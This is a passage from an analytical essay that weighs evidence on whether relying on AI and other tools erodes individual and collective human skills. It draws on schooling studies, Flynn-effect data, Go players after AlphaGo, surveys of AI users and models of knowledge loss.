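The smallest figure may also be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that the studies behind it have a serious weakness. If a bright girl has a bad day when she takes the test at eleven, her score understates her ability. If she then stays in education and scores well as an adult, the studies count some of the ability she already had as a gain from education. Studies of the reforms avoid this problem, so two points a year is probably the best estimate, at least for people who would otherwise have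 left school as soon as they could.

Many of those who left school presumably went to work, where they still had to think. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling, on average, demands more of working memory and reasoning than a job or unemployment does. If that is why schooling raises scores, a teenager who lets AI do most of her schoolwork could miss part of the gain even if she attends every lesson. However, nobody has established whether the gains from successive years add up, so it would be rash to multiply two points by ten years and predict a loss of twenty.

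It is less clear what schooling implies for adults. In the studies of reforms, the benefit was no smaller at 71 than at 18. The 71-year-olds had done no schoolwork for half a century, so if general abilities faded quickly without exercise, the gain should have disappeared. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that people with more schooling may get more complex jobs, which maintain the gain. If they are right, a tool that made those jobs simpler could cause the gain to fade. In the studies that compared people with the same childhood score, however, the benefit fell with age, from about 2.2 points per year of schooling at 18 to 0.5 at 83.

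### Which abilities school improves

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean greater general ability, just as the bookkeeper could lose points merely by getting worse at sums. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob say they couldn't settle this because most of the studies they pooled looked at separate tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) had tried to settle it in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* by studying 1,091 people from Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at eleven, in 1947. At about seventy, they took ten different tests.

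If schooling had raised a single general ability, people with more schooling should have done better on all ten tests, and most of all on the tests that depend most on that ability. Ritchie and colleagues compared this explanation with one in which schooling improves particular skills directly, and the second fitted the data better. After allowing for childhood scores, they found direct links between schooling and seven of the tests, the strongest with remembering a story. They found no direct link with three tests that depend heavily on working memory: repeating digits backwards, putting mixed letters and numbers in order, and remembering a sequence of locations.

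So schooling seems to have improved these people's skills but left their working memory much the same. Someone who did less mental work might score lower with their working memory intact, and Cash and colleagues would then be right. But the seven tests on which schooling did help included abstract reasoning and mental speed as well as memory for stories, so a loss on that many different tests would be quite general, whatever psychologists called it.

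Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, found that schooling did improve working memory, along with reasoning and knowledge, in 6,567 children aged nine to eleven. Age may explain the difference. The Scots had all had about the same amount of schooling by age eleven and diverged only later, so their results can't show how earlier schooling affected them. Working memory may respond to mental work in childhood and much less afterwards. If so, we could infer little from training studies in adults about a child who grows up with AI. Cash and colleagues list the effects of offloading in early childhood among their open questions.

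### The Flynn effect

During the twentieth century, average intelligence scores rose by about three to five points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) estimate in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* that Americans born between 1981 and 1996 would score some 10 to 16 points higher at age twenty than those born between 1946 and 1964. Pocket calculators and home computers spread during those decades, so scores can evidently rise while people hand over a good deal of mental work to machines. Scores might still have risen faster without the machines.

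Flynn didn't think the higher scores necessarily meant that younger generations had greater mental ability. The gains were largest on abstract problems, such as working out which shape completes a pattern. According to Dworak and colleagues, Flynn suggested in 2007 that people might have got better at such problems simply because society had come to value them. Luria's interviews fit this, since villagers who had been to school sorted objects in the way that tests reward. If Flynn was right, scores rose partly because people practised different skills, and a fall in scores wouldn't necessarily mean that people had lost mental ability.

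### Brothers in Norway

In several countries, intelligence test scores have stopped rising or begun to fall. Norway has unusually good records because it tests most young men for military service. Their average scores rose for those born between 1962 and 1975, then fell for those born later. One proposed explanation was that less able parents were having more children and passing on their lower ability.

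In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared brothers to test whether genetic change explained the rise and fall in Norwegian IQ scores. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, so younger brothers' genes shouldn't be systematically better or worse than older brothers'. Scores still rose and then fell within families, and these trends matched those in the population after the researchers adjusted for birth order and missing scores. The cause must therefore be something that changes over time and can affect brothers differently, such as schools, health, television or tools. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg says the analysis doesn't show which.

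Smartphones can't have started the decline, and chatbots can't have contributed to it, because both came too late. Men born in 1975 took the test at eighteen or nineteen, in about 1993 or 1994, when hardly anyone in Norway used the web. The youngest men in the study, born in 1991, took it in about 2010.

The test has stayed the same since 1954 and consists of figure puzzles, word similarities and mathematics. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the earlier rise in scores came mainly from the figure puzzles, and the later fall mainly from the word and mathematics sections. They attribute neither the rise nor the fall to a change in general ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of military testing, mentions one team that attributed the decline partly to people's reliance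 on digital tools for calculation and partly to outdated words in the test.

The Norwegian results are the closest that population data come to showing that a tool lowered intelligence scores. If the team is right, young Norwegians got worse at calculation, the task that calculators did for them. But the team inferred this explanation from the trend. To support it, researchers would have to show that men who relied more on calculators lost more points than other men on the mathematics part but not on the figure puzzles.

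### Falling scores in America and Germany

Dworak and colleagues looked at 394,378 American adults who took an online survey between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on pattern puzzles and on completing series of letters and numbers. Verbal reasoning scores changed by less than the researchers' threshold of 0.02 standard deviations a year, or about three IQ points a decade. Scores for mentally rotating three-dimensional objects rose between 2011 and 2018. If tools had weakened some capacity that all these tasks need, rotation scores should have fallen too, unless something else was raising them faster. Dworak and colleagues mention video games as a possible reason for the rise but didn't test this.

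Changes in who took the survey could also explain some of the decline. The researchers think that many early participants heard about it from a lecturer or an academic website, while later ones were more likely to find it through social media or news articles. People may also have made less effort on the puzzles over the years because it was mainly a personality survey, although that wouldn't explain why later participants did better on rotation, the hardest part. In Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), Dworak said of the lower scores, "It doesn't mean their mental ability is lower".

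German results are harder to explain away. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that pupils' scores for reasoning about figures fell by about five points in ten years. The samples were representative, and statistical checks indicated that the test measured the same ability each time. Most of the fall had happened by 2018, before the pandemic and ChatGPT. Pupils don't normally use their phones to solve figure puzzles, so if phones or other tools caused the fall, the loss had spread well beyond the tasks the tools did.

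But nobody knows whether tools were responsible. German pupils got smartphones at about the same time, and much else changed in the same years, including what they did in lessons and how they spent their evenings. A national average can't separate the effects of these changes. The Norwegian school reform was useful to researchers because it reached some municipalities years before others. If a tool spread in the same uneven way, researchers could compare pupils of the same age who got it early and late, and test them on tasks the tool doesn't do.

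### Older people who use technology

Evidence about ageing seems to suggest the opposite. In 2025, Benge and Scullin meta-analysed 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, which Margondai and colleagues describe as the largest relevant meta-analysis. People who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Benge and Scullin argued that this supports the idea that technology helps people stay mentally capable, which they call "technological reserve", over the rival idea of "digital dementia".

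Studies that link technology use to cognitive decline are hard to interpret because decline can itself make people stop using technology. Someone in the early stages may find a new phone confusing and give it up years before she is diagnosed. If a study records her phone use at seventy and her diagnosis at seventy-five, her case will add to the impression that going without a phone leads to decline, even though her decline began first.

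This could produce a large difference even if using computers had no effect on decline. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 seventy-year-olds are already in an early decline that nobody has noticed. Because of it, only 40 of them use computers, compared with 720 of the other 900. Five years later, doctors have diagnosed all 100, plus 5 per cent of the others. That amounts to 76 of the 760 computer users (10 per cent) and 69 of the 240 non-users (29 per cent), so computer users appear to have about a third of the risk.

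Researchers can reduce the problem by testing people's memory at the start and ignoring diagnoses in the first few years. But decline may begin long before tests detect it, and computer users are also likely to be richer and better educated. A trial that gave computers and lessons to a randomly chosen half of a group would be more convincing.

Even if technology does protect older people, the benefit may come from the effort of learning to use a tablet at seventy, or from messages from grandchildren that give them more to think about, rather than from handing mental work over to a device. The meta-analysis is evidence against the idea that technology does great harm to older adults, because such harm could only be masked by an even stronger tendency for healthy people to use it. It provides little evidence about children, because these older adults spent most of their lives without such devices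 and had already learned to write letters and read maps.

### A survey of AI users

Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people, published in 2025, is one of the most widely quoted studies of AI and thinking. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Gerlich found "a strong negative correlation" between frequent AI use and critical thinking. People who used AI more also did more cognitive offloading, which statistically accounted for the link. The link was strongest among younger people.

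Gerlich's survey was taken at one time, so it can't show whether AI use weakens critical thinking by increasing offloading, as the word "mediated" suggests, or whether people who think less critically offload more and therefore use AI more. If AI use has a correlation of 0.7 with offloading, and offloading has a correlation of −0.6 with critical thinking, both explanations predict a correlation of 0.7 × −0.6, or −0.42, between AI use and critical thinking.

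There is some evidence that mental ability affects how people use AI. Dolan describes experiments on reasoning puzzles in which a chatbot sometimes confidently gave wrong answers. People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to accept them. They had that ability before the experiments, so it was influencing how they used the chatbot. Using AI could also affect ability, just as a poor sense of direction could be both a cause and a result of relying on satnav.

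Psychologists have misread correlations like this before. Sala and Gobet report that chess players outscore other people on a broad range of mental tests, and musicians do too. Yet a study of twins found that those who had trained in music had the same IQ as their co-twins who hadn't. Intelligent people seem more likely to take up music and do well at it. Since experiments don't support the conclusion that music lessons make people cleverer, the same kind of correlation isn't enough to conclude that AI makes people less clever.

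Frequency of use is also a poor measure of how much thinking people give up. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) gives the example of two people who each use AI ten times, one to polish her language and the other to come up with the main argument. A survey that counts how often people use AI would give them both the same score.

### Brain recordings of essay writers

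In the other widely quoted study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with a chatbot, a search engine or neither. They recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and calculated how strongly signals from different places were connected. The more help people had, the weaker the connections were. The chatbot users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and after the first session 83 per cent couldn't accurately quote from what they had just written.

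A weaker brain signal during a task shows that the brain was working differently at the time, not whether the person has lost any ability. A difference is expected, because someone who edits a chatbot's essay is doing a different task from someone who composes every sentence. Similarly, a recording of leg muscles would find less activity in people who took the lift than in people who took the stairs, but it would not show whether the lift users could still climb.

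A weaker brain signal isn't even a reliable sign that someone is learning less. Von Bastian and colleagues point out that people who become more efficient at a task may use less energy to do it, but improvement can also come with more brain activity, so they warn against relying on any single brain measure. The failure to quote from an essay is easier to interpret, but it concerns memory for that one essay, not the general ability to remember.

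Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at most", and note that a published comment by Kohrs and colleagues (2026) documents problems with its analysis and reporting. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped, so that people who had been using the chatbot now wrote without it. Their brain connections were weaker than those of people who had always written unaided, but those people had also had three more sessions of practice at writing unaided. The session also tested essay writing, the task the chatbot had been doing. To find out whether a loss had spread, the researchers would have had to test the same people on a task the chatbot had never done for them.

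## Whether freed effort goes into new skills

If people who get a tool shift to other skills, they should improve more at those skills than colleagues who never got it. Saving time isn't enough evidence by itself. Students in Stone and Storm's study showed such a gain on a very small scale when they saved one list of words and remembered more of the next. But it takes months to build a skill, and few researchers have followed anyone for that long. The best long-term records come from the board game Go.

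### Go players after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. By the end of 2017 anyone could download a program stronger than any human. Professionals began to study with these programs, but Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that players can't use them in official matches. Better moves in matches therefore reflect better unaided performance.

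Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. They used a program called KataGo to find the best move in each position. They then took the difference between the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move actually played, and subtracted it from 100. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gave 52, the player scored 97.

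Scores changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose. Shin and colleagues also found that, after AlphaGo, players tended to depart earlier in the game from any sequence of moves already in the database. They suggest that the programs prompted players to explore new moves, which may have improved their decisions.

Players became much better at innovating after AlphaGo, but on average their new moves were still slightly worse than other moves at the same stage of the game. The new moves scored about 0.61 points lower before AlphaGo and only about 0.09 points lower afterwards.

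There is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, found that Korean professionals barely improved in the year and a half after Lee's defeat, when they could see AlphaGo's moves but not the calculations behind them. They improved much more once they could download programs that showed the chance of winning after each possible move and how play might continue. Players who couldn't use the programs because of military service didn't improve. Choi and colleagues found that, in the first thirty moves, the average gap in the chance of winning between a professional's move and the program's best one shrank from 2.47 percentage points to about 1.7. Players in Japan, where the programs attracted less interest, improved less than those in China and South Korea.

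### Understanding or memory

The improvement seems to be limited to the early part of the game. In the 2020 study, Shin and colleagues found it in the first 50 moves but not between moves 51 and 140, in games that averaged 216 moves. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found that players under 27 improved more than older players, by an extra 0.203 percentage points a move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. By a rough calculation, the first 30 moves account for about two thirds of this extra improvement.

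Players could have achieved this by memorising the openings that programs choose. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023. When they left out the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though players couldn't have memorised the whole position, because by move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before.

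The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale objects in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that Go players memorise patterns for each corner and side rather than whole positions. These patterns hardly affect one another early on, so a position can be new as a whole even when every part of it is familiar. One of the blogger's practice games reached a new position at move 7, but as of move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised in their local context. The early game also often offers more than ten moves of almost equal value, so a player can depart from KataGo's first choice and still be playing from memory.

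I think this objection is right about the tests, which can't rule out memorisation. Players may have learned more than that, since they still have to choose a pattern that suits the rest of the board. But their gain fades when the corners start to affect one another, as we would expect if they had mostly memorised.

Players may also have improved later in the game in a way that these scores miss. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "tension", which is how strongly the fate of one part of the board depends on what happens elsewhere. In professional games, tension was roughly level from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since. If professionals now reach more complicated positions and make mistakes no bigger than before, they have improved.

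To confirm this, researchers would have to compare players' mistakes before and after 2016 in positions of equal tension, which Cerioli and colleagues didn't do. The rise began when programs were still weaker than professionals, so superhuman programs can't have started it. High tension isn't a sign of skill in itself, because beginners' games have the most tension.

The top player can hold his own against AI deep into a game. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world number one, beat KataGo by two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap, a match Lantz discusses with a Go teacher in *go lives*. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he started the deciding game 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5. He therefore lost only about seven points to the program over the game, although he had five hours to think and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. KataGo had usually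 crushed other professionals who received the same handicap, so his win may be better evidence of his own ability than of what professionals have learned from AI.

### What the players stopped doing

Go is an unusual case of reallocation because professionals handed over some of the work of reviewing games but still play the games themselves. Shin Jinseo, whom Choi and colleagues quote, said that players used to replay their games together and discuss which moves were mistakes. Programs made this discussion "almost meaningless" by showing how much each move changed the chance of winning. Professionals have since become better at openings, but nobody has tested whether they have become worse at judging a finished game without a program.

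Chess players had a similar experience earlier. Choi and colleagues describe a study by Gaessler and Piezunka, who used the fact that Western Europeans had access to chess computers from 1977 and Soviet players only from 1989. Players weaker than the computers improved, probably because they had more chances to practise. Those computers were still worse than the best humans, whereas Go programs were better than everyone. Go professionals at every level improved, though the weaker ones improved most.

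Professionals also have a strong reason to learn, because they will soon have to play without the program. Amateurs who play online can keep it open on a second screen. In *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a Go teacher estimates that about half the pupils at an online school had used AI in at least one game, and one in ten did so habitually. These were practice games with no prizes or ratings. Pupils who confessed often said they were stuck or curious, and felt they were still making their own decisions and improving. This is one teacher's recollection, but it shows how the same program can have opposite effects, because a professional who reviews a game afterwards has already tried to find the right move, while a pupil who looks at the screen during a game skips that attempt.

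### What office workers say they do instead

In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. The workers reported putting less effort into producing material and more into checking it, combining it with other material and steering the AI. If their reports are accurate, they were practising new skills.

But the survey relied on people's own accounts of what they were doing and didn't measure how well they did it. Someone who used to write one report a day and now checks ten may be learning to spot errors or learning to skim. According to Riva and colleagues, workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. This fits the idea that some people check carefully and others don't, though people who think critically may trust AI less to begin with.

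Margondai and colleagues argue that people should move towards specifying tasks, checking results and overseeing AI systems. They find support for this in experiments, but say the shift is barely visible in labour-market data so far.

### Accepting wrong answers

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's experiments suggest that many people don't check AI's answers well. Dolan reports that participants solving reasoning puzzles with a sometimes mistaken chatbot frequently submitted its wrong answers as their own. A large proportion still accepted wrong answers when offered bonuses for correct ones. People who enjoy hard thinking were better at spotting the errors. Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of AI's answers "cognitive surrender", and Shaw thinks people slip into it without noticing.

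It can be sensible to accept an answer without checking it, because checking helps only if a person is fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot solves 80 of 100 puzzles and a woman working alone would solve 60. If she accepts all the chatbot's answers, she scores 80. If she rejects half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and 60 per cent of her replacements are right, she scores about 83. But if she rejects a fifth of the right answers instead of a tenth, she scores slightly less than 80.

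A bonus gives people a reason to try harder, but it doesn't give them that ability. Still, some people who accept wrong answers could probably do better if something made them stop and think. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 American adults recommendations from an AI system. When the researchers made it harder to simply go along with the recommendations, participants relied less on those they shouldn't have trusted, but they also liked the system less.

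People also need to find out about their mistakes to get better at checking. When a Go player reviews a bad move, a Go program shows her chance of winning drop from 60 to 40 per cent. A worker who passes on a wrong figure may never hear about it. If AI makes five errors in every hundred answers and the worker notices three, she can't learn from the other two. Years of such work might make her more confident without improving her checking.

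### Checking work one can't do

Some kinds of checking are easy to learn without learning to do the work. When the bookkeeper multiplied 306 by 238 and got 72,728, someone who had never learned long multiplication could have caught the mistake by adding up digits. The digits of 306 add up to nine, so 306 is a multiple of nine, and so is any whole number multiplied by 306. The digits of the right answer, 72,828, add up to 27, a multiple of nine, but the digits of 72,728 add up to 26, so that answer must be wrong.

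But this test misses other mistakes. If she types 2,380 instead of 238, she gets 728,280, whose digits also add up to 27. To catch that error, she needs a feel for how big the answer should be, which people usually get from doing sums.

Most professional work has no mechanical step, like adding up digits, that is separate from judgement. To judge whether a patent claims too much, for example, a lawyer has to think about how else it could have been worded, which is a large part of drafting. The patent trial is weakly consistent with this, since only the senior lawyers clearly became better at reviewing.

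Riva and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI. This suggests that people who are good at checking an AI's work could usually have done the work themselves. However, the results varied widely, and most of the experiments used older systems that classified things or made predictions.

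None of this evidence compares people who learned to do a job with people who learned only to check it. A firm could make that comparison by spending the same number of hours teaching half its new bookkeepers to prepare accounts and the other half to check accounts prepared by AI. It would then give everyone accounts containing planted errors, including some of a kind neither group had seen. I expect those who had only checked to do well on familiar errors and badly on new ones, but a well-designed course in checking could quite possibly beat ordinary experience.

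### Getting better at using AI

People might also become skilled at working with AI. Riva and colleagues describe research by Shao and colleagues, in which American professionals did tasks from their own occupations with one of five AI agents. Across 386 sessions, people who clarified the goal tended to get better results, but those who just exchanged more messages did not. Workers in the top quarter did better than the agent alone in 74 per cent of comparisons, compared with 27 per cent for those in the bottom quarter.

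Some of this large difference may be due to chance rather than skill, because Shao and colleagues ranked the workers by the same results they were comparing. If a hundred people each toss a coin four times, the top quarter will have more heads than the bottom quarter, even though nobody is better at tossing coins. Some of the difference between workers was presumably real. To find out how much, the researchers would have to rank people on one set of tasks and compare them on another.

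These results also don't show that people improve with use. Less skilled workers came to trust the agents more during the study, which could be a problem if their judgement didn't improve as well. It is also unclear how much of the skill would carry over to other tasks or a different AI system. People who learn to state exactly what they want can use that skill with any system or human colleague, but those who learn which phrases make one chatbot give longer answers may have to start again when the company updates it. A useful study would follow new users for six months, then compare them with beginners on an unfamiliar system and an unfamiliar kind of task.

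### Where the effort went

People can put the effort a tool saves into something harder or something easier, or they can do less. No study in the fields covered here has shown someone moving from a task that a machine took over to a more demanding one and becoming good at it, as the bookkeeper would if she gave up sums and mastered analysis. In randomised trials, the Middlebury students with AI wrote less, read more and remembered more a week later, and the senior lawyers became better at reviewing, but reading isn't clearly harder than writing, or reviewing than drafting. Go professionals may be the best example of people taking on harder problems, but nobody has yet found an improvement in the complicated middle of the game, where those problems arise.

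Researchers have more often seen people move to easier work than to new skills. Shaw and Nave's participants read an answer and passed it on when they could have solved the puzzle themselves. Some developers learning the Trio library with an AI assistant spent much of their time writing requests to it, and the group with AI learned less about the library. But these were short tasks done for researchers, and people building a career may behave differently.

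There is also plenty of evidence that people put less effort into the task the tool does. College students spent less time on word problems after ChatGPT came out, the dosimetrist stopped after one or two plans, and people who had just lost an AI assistant skipped more reading questions. But such evidence usually covers only one task, so it can't show whether people dropped the effort or moved it elsewhere. If a student finishes her algebra twenty minutes early, a mathematics platform's records will look the same whether she then practises the guitar or goes to bed.

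## Whether a group stays capable when its members know less

Someone can know less than her grandparents did and still belong to a society that can do far more than theirs, because she can rely on specialists, books and machines. So even people who accept that tools weaken individual skills can argue that little is lost, as long as the group keeps those skills somewhere. But a group can lose a skill even if its members are no less clever than before.

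### Why a skill needs enough learners

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how a skill such as canoe-building passes from one generation to the next. Everyone in the younger generation tries to copy the best builder. Most end up worse than she is, because they can't see everything she knows and misunderstand some of what they do see. Occasionally someone ends up better, through luck or a useful mistake. The next generation then tries to copy the best of these learners.

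Let α be how far below the model's level a learner most commonly ends up, and let β measure how widely the results are spread. If *N* people try to learn, the group's average skill changes each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The −α term is the loss from imperfect copying. The other term is the gain from following only the best of the *N* learners, who is likely to be more skilled when more people try.

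If a builder scores 100, with α at 10 and β at 2, about one learner in 150 will match or beat her. In a group of ten learners, the chance that anyone does is only about one in fifteen, and the average falls by 4.2 points a generation. With 100 learners it rises by 0.4 points, and with 1,000 it rises by 5. The skill survives only if more than about 83 people try to learn it. A harder skill, with α at 16, would need about 1,670 learners.

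Henrich assumes that every group has the same mental abilities, so a small group in this model loses its canoes only because too few people try to build them. The model doesn't include machines, but a tool that takes over a skill also reduces the number of people who try to learn it. If only forty people in a country of 50 million still learn a skill, the country could lose it as easily as a small island could.

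### Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing spears and many kinds of net. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from about the last 3,500 years. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period.

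Henrich thinks that isolation explains both changes, because a smaller pool of learners can keep improving an easy skill while losing a hard one. He estimates that about 800 Tasmanians at a time were available to learn a typical craft. In the canoe example, that would be more than enough to keep improving the easier skill, but the harder one would decline by about 1.5 points a generation. He argues that climate can't explain the changes, because people in Tierra del Fuego, which is at least as cold and wet, had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They had also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

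In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute most of this. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians certainly gave up, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. Henrich had suggested that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so Tasmanians might have stopped making the tools because they had lost the harder skill of making the clothing. But they may never have had that skill, which makes its loss difficult to show. Even the evidence that they once fished is uncertain, because the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

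The archaeologists also doubt that people in small societies usually copy the best performer. Several field studies found that children learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where they learn only from parents, the size of the group makes no difference. Henrich's model already allowed for some learning from parents. In it, as long as people sometimes copy the best performer, the change is slower but the skill needs just as many learners.

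Eight studies tested population size alongside other explanations for the complexity of a society's tools or culture. Only two found that size mattered, and neither accounted for larger societies having more specialists. Four of the other six found a link only with environmental risk. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the model in which groups lose skills when too few people learn them. The model may fit modern professions better, since a trainee surgeon can seek out the best surgeon in the hospital or watch one on video.

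### Connections and written instructions

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) extends the argument from the size of a group to the connections between its members. A learner benefits from a large population only if she can observe or talk to many of the people in it. The paper describes an experiment in which the first generation were experts and each later generation learned from the one before. When participants had fewer people to learn from, skill fell faster and settled at a lower level. This is better evidence than the Tasmanian case because the researchers controlled how many people each learner could copy, although a laboratory task is much simpler than a craft.

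They also argue that most inventions combine or slightly improve existing ideas. For example, at least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna says that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart".

Writing, printing and the internet help groups keep skills by making it easier to copy them accurately. If good written instructions reduced α for the harder canoe skill from 16 to 10, the group would need only about 83 learners instead of 1,670. So Thamus may have been right that writing would weaken each Egyptian's memory and still have given his kingdom bad advice. But instructions preserve a skill only if people use them to practise it. If people stop building canoes and later need them again, they may have to build several bad ones before they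 find out what the instructions left out.

### A claim about brain size

In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and concluded that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago, after a long period of growth. They suggested, partly by analogy with ants, that people needed less brain tissue once they could rely on shared knowledge and group decisions.

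Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such shrinkage. They pointed out that only about two dozen of the skulls came from the period that mattered, and these were from widely separated places where complex societies arose at different times. Even if brains did shrink, that wouldn't show that shared knowledge was the reason. It would also show very little about the effects of calculators or AI, because evolution takes many generations and brain size is only a rough guide to ability.

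### When a tool supplies the answers

In Henrich's model everyone tries to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) considers what happens when people can get good advice without learning much. Its model has two kinds of knowledge, general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works and what symptoms her patient has. She can learn little from the symptoms if she doesn't understand the disease, so each kind of knowledge makes the other more useful.

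When a doctor thinks hard about a case, she learns about her patient and also a little about the disease, which other doctors can use. Her contribution to the profession's knowledge is too small to affect her own results, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make, as do other doctors. But together these contributions keep the profession's knowledge up to date as diseases and treatments change. If an AI system gives doctors accurate advice about each patient, they have less reason to work cases out themselves. Their decisions improve at first, but they add less to the profession's knowledge.

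A simplified version with made-up figures shows how that can leave everyone worse off. In this version, the quality of decisions is general knowledge multiplied by knowledge of the case, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Doctors start with 0.8 and 0.6, which gives 0.48. AI advice raises knowledge of the case to 0.9, so quality jumps to 0.72. If doctors then learn so much less that general knowledge gradually drops to 0.5, quality falls to 0.45, below where it began. If general knowledge drops only to 0.7, quality settles at 0.63 and the AI has helped. Doctors also save effort in both cases, which is a benefit in the model.

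In the main version of the real model, more accurate advice always lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge. Some accuracy can still leave people better off overall, but beyond a certain point the loss of knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. The stock falls to zero, however large it was, if the advice is accurate enough and effort is very sensitive to reward. The economists put the threshold for sensitivity at an elasticity of 4, which means that people cut their effort by about a third when the benefit of further effort falls by 10 per cent. If effort is less sensitive than that, the stock shrinks as the advice improves but never reaches zero.

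The economists call their analysis "purely theoretical", and Riva and colleagues describe the loss of shared knowledge in this model as possible but not observed in any organisation. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the economists don't estimate how strongly effort responds to reward, although their prediction of collapse depends on it. The response probably varies between professions. Acemoglu and his co-authors note, for example, that years of compulsory medical training guarantee some learning whatever the reward.

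Other assumptions also matter a great deal. The model treats advice about a case as worthless to someone with no general knowledge. But if an AI system recommends the right pills, the patient may recover even though the doctor can't explain why. The main version also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already false in mathematics, where AI systems find new results and computers can check the proofs. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some knowledge, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it.

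Finally, each generation in the model makes its decisions and then disappears. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real generations overlap, and argues that including older people would change the model's main results about stability. This is fair, since a retired doctor can still teach. But she can only teach what she learned herself, so if her students rely on AI to think for them throughout their careers, the problem may just arrive a generation later.

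Perhaps the closest thing to direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Programmers who once shared problems and solutions publicly may now solve them privately with a chatbot. But some may have moved their discussions to company websites or private groups, where researchers can't count them. Programmers may also use the time they save to solve harder problems and publish those solutions. Kallel and El Louadi say that the model's central mechanism would fail if people generally did this. They cite workplace studies in which people with AI worked faster and turned to other activities, but those studies measured productivity rather than contributions to public knowledge.

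One of the model's remedies is to deliberately make AI advice less accurate, which would be hard to defend to a patient who got the wrong diagnosis. The other is to share human knowledge more effectively, which always makes people better off in the model. A hospital could do this by having doctors write up cases where they disagreed with the AI and turned out to be right.

### The cases a machine leaves behind

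The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another way a group can depend on skills it no longer practises. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator of a chemical plant, for example, watches a control system that works well nearly all the time, and takes over when something unusual happens. These are the hardest moments of the job, and the operator gets little practice for them. Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of automated plants had often learned by running the process by hand, so their employers were relying on skills that the next generation would have no chance to learn.

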